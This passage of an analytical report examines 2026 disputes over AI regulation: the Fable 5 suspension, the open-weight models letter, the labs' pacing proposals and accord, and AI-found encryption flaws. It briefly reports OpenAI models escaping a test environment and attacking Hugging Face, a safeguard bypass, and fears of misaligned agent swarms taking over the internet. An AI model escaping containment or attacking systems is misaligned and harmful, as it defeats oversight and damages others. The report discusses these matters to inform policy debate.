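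Katie Moussouris, who had helped rewrite the Wassenaar text, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and thought they showed defensive work. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was one of the few outsiders who could judge from the document itself, but she may not have been independent. Axios reported that Anthropic had brought in a researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, someone who had helped create the Defense Department's bug-bounty programme, and that description fits her. Officials responded by calling the researcher a "radical Democrat", which had no bearing on whether the assessment was right.

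The signers also claimed that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, while attackers would keep using whatever they had. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, pointed out that the signers' claims were in tension. If other models can do the same work, defenders lost little, but if defenders lost a great deal, Fable must have been better, and a bypass of its safeguards mattered more. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, complained that some signers had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down.

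Both claims can be true if Fable was better at most security work but the ability Amazon had unlocked was common. Researchers could test that by comparing several models on the same tasks, though they would need Amazon's report to choose the tasks. Korman also noted that most defenders had never had access to Mythos, so its withdrawal could not have hurt them.

### A signature and a shutdown

Rival labs stood to win customers while Fable was off, but they could also expect the same treatment. Anthropic said that no developer could protect perfectly against bypasses, and that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later made their fear of this look reasonable. Because OpenAI and Google had this reason of their own to oppose the order, opposition from either company would have been only modest evidence that the order was wrong.

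Most of the letter's signers had some commercial interest, since they used such models to protect their employers or built them into security products. Stamos was chief product officer of a security startup. The signers also knew the subject better than almost anybody without a stake in it. Chatham House, which sells no security tools, criticised the government's unpredictability and the exclusion of allies, but it treated concern about Mythos as legitimate. Its objection was more limited than the signers' and probably sounder.

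The signers asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with transparent enforcement. Anthropic more specifically said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Such a law would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals, which counts in the proposal's favour, but Anthropic also has plenty to gain from a predictable process after losing its best product to an improvised order. The common scale for bypasses deserves more suspicion, because the companies that would help write it would have their own products rated on it, and their idea of a minor bypass may differ from the public's.

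Signing had few consequences for most people, though the attack on the outside researcher showed that criticising the administration carried some risk. Anthropic lost about two and a half weeks of sales from its best public model. According to Politico, the company had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which shows that it was willing to risk a confrontation but not that Fable was safe.

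## The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5 came back online, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, leaving officials in Washington to deal with a model that no American company could switch off. Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within eleven days, after which anybody could download and run it.

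### An old plan for a ban

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that Kimi had revived the idea of restricting Chinese AI models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, the trade blacklist it had used against NSO. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months.

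David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors, and he urged the rest of Silicon Valley to take a side. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. That week, officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable by training a model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for such copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

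Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their lead. They worked out a reply in private messages and calls, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X.

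### What the signers argued

In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signers argued that open models let a hospital or a small firm build on advanced AI without training its own model or paying top prices for routine work. They said these customers could also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition would spread from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications.

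On security, the signers accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argued that many outside researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If the country relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

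The signers called distillation a widely used way to improve and test models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, but wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies. They also asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared training data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

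The signatories never mentioned China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) pointed out. They also did not say when a restriction would stop being premature. TechRadar thought the wording was vague enough to be read in several ways, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

### What the signers sell

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed the letter by 3 August. Most had a clear commercial reason to sign.

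| Main business | Examples | Interest in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Every extra model in use needs hardware |
| Computing power for rent | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Customers rent servers to run the models |
| Distributing models and tools | Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio | Open models are their stock in trade |
| Developing open models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | A restriction could reach their own products |
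| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Their startups pay less for AI |
| Products built on AI | Replit, Perplexity, Box | Cheaper supplies and more suppliers |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Open models undercut their prices |

*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, did not sign on the first day but had signed by Monday. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. If so, OpenAI and Google signed against their own interests, which would make their signatures the best evidence in the letter.

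That reading is weakest for Google. It publishes its own open models, Gemma, and its cloud business sells access to other companies' open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes. Its executives were also reportedly among those who worried about OpenAI and Anthropic beforehand. Musk said on the first day that he fully supported the letter, according to 杨's Chinese news report *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*.

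OpenAI had more to lose, but signing did not require it to change its position much. It had already released an open model. Two days before the letter, its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework, which the letter did not rule out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet lawmakers and the White House the following week about upcoming models. Sacks was publicly accusing the closed labs of seeking a monopoly, so not signing would have been awkward.

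Invented figures show how much this pressure matters. Suppose a regulator thinks restrictions on open models are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If a closed lab could stay out without criticism, it might sign 40 per cent of the time when restrictions are harmful and 10 per cent when they are not. Its signature would then raise the regulator's estimate of the probability of harm to 80 per cent. If pressure raises those signing rates to 90 and 75 per cent, a signature raises the estimate only to about 55 per cent. The events of that weekend look more like the second case, at least for OpenAI.

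### The same labs against copying

Three months earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had united to make their models harder to copy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that they were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

Someone who wants to distil a closed model can open many accounts, ask the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers as training data. Each account may look like an ordinary heavy user. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by PBS, compared finding the culprits to looking for needles in an enormous haystack, but thought labs could do it better by sharing information. Once one lab has spotted a pattern, it can help the others recognise it.

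All three firms lose when somebody reproduces an expensive model cheaply, so their cooperation is what Olson would predict of a few large firms. It gives regulators little evidence about whether distillation harms the public. The July signers condemned only "unlawful" extraction and defended the ordinary kind, so OpenAI and Google could sign without giving up their joint effort.

The word "unlawful" is hard to apply here. The labs complained that the copiers broke their terms of service. After *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is probably not a hacking crime by itself, and suing a company in China for breach of contract is unlikely to achieve much. The facts were also in dispute. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusation and called distillation common in both countries. OpenAI's president,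 Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

### Why Anthropic stayed out

On Monday 27 July Dario Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect American labs from competition but would not stop criminals, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing the models.

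He agreed with the signers about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signers' wording was softer than his summary, since they wrote that openness "may be" an important path to safety. But they discussed only cyberattacks and left out biological weapons, the strongest case against their position.

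Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All three would help Anthropic to some degree. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors. The tests would cover Claude too, but a closed lab that failed one could add a filter on its own servers, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can remove any filter that comes with it.

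Amodei's rejection of a ban is closer to a statement against interest, since cheap Chinese models take customers from Claude. But he made it after several days of accusations, when supporting a ban would have been damaging. The *Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei denied seeking a ban but openly supported other restrictions, so both accounts may be accurate.

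Constantin accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had objected in June when the government switched off the company's own model. The charge is only partly fair, since Anthropic had called that month for a legal process to block unsafe releases, and mandatory testing fits that process.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as isolated in Washington and among developers, though it remained very successful, with a valuation of $965 billion in May. Anthropic's name was still missing from the letter in mid-September. By the end of November, the company had made only one change to its own statement, a correction on 28 July that credited another organisation's research.

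### Do open models help attackers or defenders?

The day before the letter appeared, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI (2026), the American institute, reports that they tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. In another test, which used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time.

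Officials who feared that Kimi matched the best American models at hacking were therefore wrong in July. But Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public versions keep. The institutes concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had let it in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what Kimi could do against a real company.

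The gap between open and closed models is also closing. Britain's AISI compared GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking in June 2026, with older closed models and estimated that it trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. When a closed lab discovers that its newest model can find serious flaws, defenders with early access have roughly four to seven months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

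The signers' comparison with open-source software is weaker than it seems. People who run a web server want its flaws fixed because those flaws endanger them, but a criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a safer version, since weak safeguards endanger other people. Outside researchers can still learn from open models how to build safer ones, but they can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

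An incident that month supports the signers better. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, which rates labs' safety practices, thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

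These tests measure what models can do, but there is much less evidence about what criminals have done with the models. Nobody monitors a model that runs on a criminal's own server. The signers wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they also said that modified copies are hard to trace. A government that waited for demonstrated harm would therefore probably act too late. The danger would be greatest in biology, where an epidemic might be the first clear evidence of harm.

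### A ban on something anyone can download

A ban can stop an American company from using a foreign model openly, but it does little about copies people have already downloaded. Tom's Hardware wrote that this could make an outright ban nearly impossible.

The government could still exert some control over large models through cloud companies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, and most users would have to rent servers. An order to American cloud companies would cut off most of their customers, but it would work less well against the users who worry officials most, such as foreign intelligence agencies, which could rent or buy machines elsewhere.

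A rule for American developers would be easy to enforce, but if Chinese labs kept publishing, models with the same abilities would arrive from abroad some months later. China might restrict publication itself, as Lawfare reported that Beijing was considering export limits on open-weight models. The article in Just Security proposed making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model. That would give foreign labs a commercial reason to take the tests, though it would not stop people from downloading untested models.

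### What the government did

According to the *Times*, the administration backed off after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. The voluntary testing framework it adopted in early August covers closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight lab on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile added its own defences, including one that stops users from editing the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

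The letter may have contributed to this restraint, but officials had shelved similar plans in 2025 without such a letter. They also had diplomatic reasons to wait. TechRadar reported that the administration had earlier kept the Chinese lab DeepSeek off the blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department required overseas data centres using advanced American chips to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China and Russia. Amodei had asked for action against such workarounds. The issue had more to do with Nvidia's chip sales than with the signers' letter. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the department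 acted, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### How much 270 signatures prove

The signers stood to gain from cheap models, as did their customers, including many hospitals and small firms that could not have organised a campaign. A crackdown would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic most. People who might suffer a cyberattack or an engineered disease had an opposing interest, but no company spoke for them.

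Independent commentators were divided, but few supported a blanket ban. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He is a researcher, so he had a small stake in the outcome. An article in Just Security called for testing, and Papadatos opposed releasing dangerous abilities at all. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the *Times* that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Two non-profits, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, signed the letter, but they get much of their income from technology companies.

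The signers offered no data for their security claim. The institutes' tests support them on Kimi's abilities but count against them on its safeguards, and nobody has measured whether defenders gain more than attackers. Instead of restrictions, the signers proposed public money and narrower legal remedies, which don't address what to do about a model that a test has shown to be dangerous. Amodei's proposal covers that case, so it deserves more attention, even though it suits Anthropic.

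The companies gave up very little by signing the letter, and for most of them it was good marketing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, so they had something to lose from cheaper competition, but they also rent out the computers on which open models run. Anthropic lost goodwill by refusing to sign, which suggests it held its objections firmly. But it sold only closed models, so it might have refused for commercial reasons alone.

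## Rival labs ask for limits, late 2026

In the weeks before the July letter on open-weight models, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating the most capable AI models, including their own. Two years earlier, OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 1047. By the end of November, all three labs were calling for some kind of limit on their own work. Critics suspected them of wanting rules that only large labs could comply with.

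### Three plans and a petition

Amodei published the first plan in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Altman and Hassabis followed within five weeks. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body that could set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. None wanted a broad crackdown on the industry. They differed over how much power to give Washington. Amodei wanted an agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

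Many of the labs' employees also wanted a slowdown. About a thousand signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who were safety researchers at OpenAI until it fired them, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories were at OpenAI. In August, more than 100 companies signed a joint letter on cyber defence. The employees' signatures are probably the better evidence, since many of them presumably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

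### From an essay to a White House accord

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also pointed to the incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. He thought that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as that one, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

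He proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

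Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed by lunchtime, and in the evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced models illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The posts required almost no sacrifice from the rivals, so they are weak evidence of their motives either way.

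On 29 September President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

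The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duty, but it left open turning its measures into law later. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes the president's description in its headline, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In this unenforceable accord, the labs accepted outside audits, a requirement that Wiener had dropped from SB 53 under pressure.

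### What each lab would make law

According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the labs spoke out again within hours of one another on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases.

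Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei fears that each model shortens the work on its successor, so that new generations arrive faster and faster. The wait would limit a lab to about six generations a year at 60 days, or four at 90 days, and give its staff time to test each model. Outsiders cannot see which model a lab's programmers are using, so the rule would depend on the evaluators inside the lab.

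Altman and Brockman gave a different reason for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wanted "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and wanted labs to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as something for the labs to agree on among themselves. The education technologist Stephen Downes noted that OpenAI would track progress with perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His complaint is fair until OpenAI says where the first limit should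 be.

Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. His endorsement commits Google to very little, though its earlier policy paper was more specific. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared such papers from five companies in early November. The table combines its findings with the later essays.

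| Company | What it wants from government rules | What it would leave to companies, or has not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Audits, evaluators inside labs, the 60- to 90-day wait, and an agency that can block a release | Little, but it follows only some of this so far |
| OpenAI | Audits, a public safety plan and incident reports in every state law | Whether the government may stop a release, and where its capability limits would lie |
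| Google | Annual audits, and certification before a much more capable release | Companies would certify themselves, to a body that the industry pays for |
| Microsoft | Licences for releasing powerful models and for the data centres that train them | How far its 2023 plan still stands |
| Meta | Early government access to partly trained models | Outside audits, which its policy essay does not mention |

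OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but now wants every state to require audits, which neither California nor New York does. Meta's position has changed least. Zuckerberg wrote that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, whereas Amodei wants labs to wait two or three months before building on a new model. Both men signed the accord, so it probably requires little of either company.

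The choice of auditor matters too. Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, an arrangement similar to one that has already caused disputes under California's law. Anthropic's framework includes assigning assessors to companies at random, so that they have less reason to please a company in the hope of getting more work.

### Fixed costs and a seat at the table

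David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that audits and risk assessments "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab that sells a single family of models. He said the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that assessing and auditing one model costs $3 million. A lab with one family of models might pay that three times a year, which is trivial if it takes in tens of billions of dollars. A company that builds 300 custom models for 300 clients would owe $900 million and would have to close. Its clients would then buy from the large lab, which would have gained a market by asking for safety rules.

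Whether the rule would favor large labs depends on which models it covers. The California and New York laws spare smaller developers, and a federal law could do the same. Amodei's outline is for "frontier" legislation, so it may not cover Sacks's example. But an exemption could also leave out small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which worry safety advocates. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and investors in startups do better when large labs have no regulatory advantage.

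Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses, raised a different objection by asking who gets to define the rules for AI. An exemption for small firms doesn't settle that question. The six companies in the accord agreed to meet to set standards, and Cohere is not one of them. Google wants the industry to fund the body that would certify models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs were already complaining in August about the government's testing rules not being public. A lab that helps write the rules may propose a threshold that looks neutral but suits its own products, or a test that it can easily pass.

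The speed limit could also favour the leader, because the lab in front stays there if every lab has to keep the same pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. But a wait before using new models for research would most slow the lab whose new models are best at research, which may well be Anthropic. The limit's effect on competition is therefore hard to predict.

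Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December, so no capture had yet occurred under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The voluntary accord may have reduced the pressure for such a law, which would be closer to corrosive capture. But Trump had resisted new AI safety rules, and two months after signing the accord Amodei wrote that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

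### What the labs have given up

On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for limits was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Anthropic has partly met that test. It began working with embedded evaluators, postponed its frontier model releases, and delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

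A six-week delay matters in so fast a market, but outsiders have only the companies' explanations for it. A company can postpone a share sale because investors are nervous. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A delay that a lab presents as its own choice may therefore have been the government's decision.

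OpenAI's firing of the three safety researchers counts against it. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing". The three told the company's safety committees that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. OpenAI presumably has its own account, but a lab that wants outside scrutiny would not want its staff to be afraid of working with outsiders.

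Commentators outside the labs mostly agreed that the labs should slow down, and many thought the labs were asking for too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the second essay a step in the right direction, but his *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not want Amodei to decide the pace.

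This agreement supports the labs' claim that some limit is needed, but it is much weaker evidence for the particular limits they chose. Criticism that a proposal is too weak also fits poorly with Sacks's account, in which the labs want heavy rules to crush small competitors. It fits better with Berkowitz's suspicion that the labs want mild rules soon to avoid harsh ones later. Outsiders can't easily check the labs' factual claims, especially the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, because the labs hold the evidence. Evaluators with employee-like access could check it, so the labs would do more to support their case by accepting such evaluators than by publishing another essay.

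### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). No ruling seems to have come by early December.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because customers then get less for their money. A good motive is usually not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. But competitors may lobby together, as the Court held in 1961 in a case about railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against truckers. Labs may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a speed limit on all of them, though a private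 agreement on the same limit could be illegal.

To win, the subscribers would have to show that the labs made an agreement, not merely that they shared opinions such as "Dario is right." A case that relied on the posts of 12 September would look weak, especially as the labs kept improving their models. The regular meetings under the accord are riskier for the companies. Discussing test methods there is probably safe, but discussing release dates would not be. A president's approval does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

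Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The suit strengthens his argument and weakens Sacks's dare. A single lab can lawfully slow down, but it then loses customers to labs that don't, and the labs cannot agree to slow down together without legal risk. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would face the same problem unless Congress or a regulator adopted it.

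### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

Five days after the November essays, Anthropic and OpenAI made a joint statement about a much narrower danger. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, in which anybody can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret key can unlock it. The method is safe only while nobody can work out the secret key from the published one. Doing so would mean solving a mathematical problem that takes impossibly long, such as splitting a huge number into its two prime factors.

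A large quantum computer could solve the older problems, so in 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" standards that use different ones, mostly about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Companies had been planning to spread the switch over several years.

In the statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two firms said that while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in certain encryption methods that internet users rely on. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The firms did not name the methods, but said the NIST standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat.

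VandeHei gives a more alarming account, reporting that at least three labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This had been kept secret since the summer. The administration asked the labs to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, adds that the agency was considering tighter restrictions.

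On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA protects American systems, but it also reads foreign messages, and in the 1990s it sought limits on commercial encryption so that it could keep doing so. A weakness known only to the agency and a few labs would help it eavesdrop, and a pause in research would help keep the weakness secret. The warning is credible because telling everyone to replace the weak methods gives up that advantage. Moving quickly matters because new encryption protects only new messages, and anyone who has recorded old ones can store them until they can be decrypted.

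The joint statement backed faster migration. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with the critical ones. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The labs did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser is highly respected in her field, but she also co-founded an encryption company. Sacks makes much the same argument against slowing AI in general, and the labs reject it there. The labs' two positions are easier to reconcile if one accepts that the flaws already exist, so finding them early gives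 defenders time, whereas a dangerous model does not exist until somebody trains it. But a thief who stole the labs' method would also gain from the research.

### Claims that outsiders cannot test

Almost everyone who uses the internet benefits from stronger encryption, and the organisations that have to replace old systems bear the cost. The two labs also benefit, because finding a flaw in the internet's encryption advertises how capable their models are, and because they can continue research that a pause would have interrupted.

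Outsiders cannot check the finding while its details stay secret. Anybody with a card could repeat Blaze's attack on Clipper, which made it convincing but also available to cheaters. The NSA's warning is the best substitute for an independent check, since the agency employs some of the world's best codebreakers and could judge the work. Outsiders also cannot tell whether "no immediate threat" and "plausibly could" describe the same amount of computing power.

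A second discovery was easier to assess. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the new standards that everyone is supposed to adopt. Anthropic published papers on the attack, and experts noted that it needs impractical amounts of computing power. Cryptographers were still worried enough to form an emergency Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to the joint statement, the two discoveries are unrelated. Switching to the new standards still looks sensible because the old methods have the more pressing problem, but attacks tend to improve. Organisations can protect themselves by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker would have to break both.

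The companies offered a real alternative to the pause. It requires them to migrate early, which is expensive, and to keep the methods secret, which means giving up scientific credit for what may be a famous result. The safeguards will probably also block some honest cryptographers. A pause would have cost the companies more, and the statement left out whether either firm had agreed to one.

Google did not sign, although VandeHei names it as the third lab and says it also welcomed the NSA's guidance. Its findings were apparently less advanced, so it may have had less to announce.

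## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below answers the six questions for each of the eight disputes, describing the companies on one side. For the hacking act, on which the industry never united, those are the security firms that wanted the act to be read narrowly. For copyright, they are the manufacturers and studios that opposed exemptions for researchers.

| Dispute, and what the companies wanted | Who gains and who loses? | Do people without a stake agree? | Could outsiders check the claims, and did they hold? | Did they offer an alternative? | Did members pay a cost? | Who stayed out? |
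|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption: no weak keys or guaranteed access | Vendors and most users gain; police and some victims lose | Mostly, but less on seized phones | Technical claims held; nobody could check lost sales | Key recovery, in return for exports | Little, except Apple | AT&T and RSA in December 1993; BlackBerry |
| Hacking-tool exports: drop the 2015 draft | Vendors and researchers gain; spyware's targets may lose | Yes, but campaigners wanted a better rule | Yes, and they held, except forecasts of ruin | Yes, but after the campaigners | Little | Spyware sellers, European vendors |
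| Hacking act: a narrow reading | Testers gain; firms that dislike testing lose | Mostly, but not EPIC | Yes, and they held | A test based on technical barriers | Little | Google, Microsoft |
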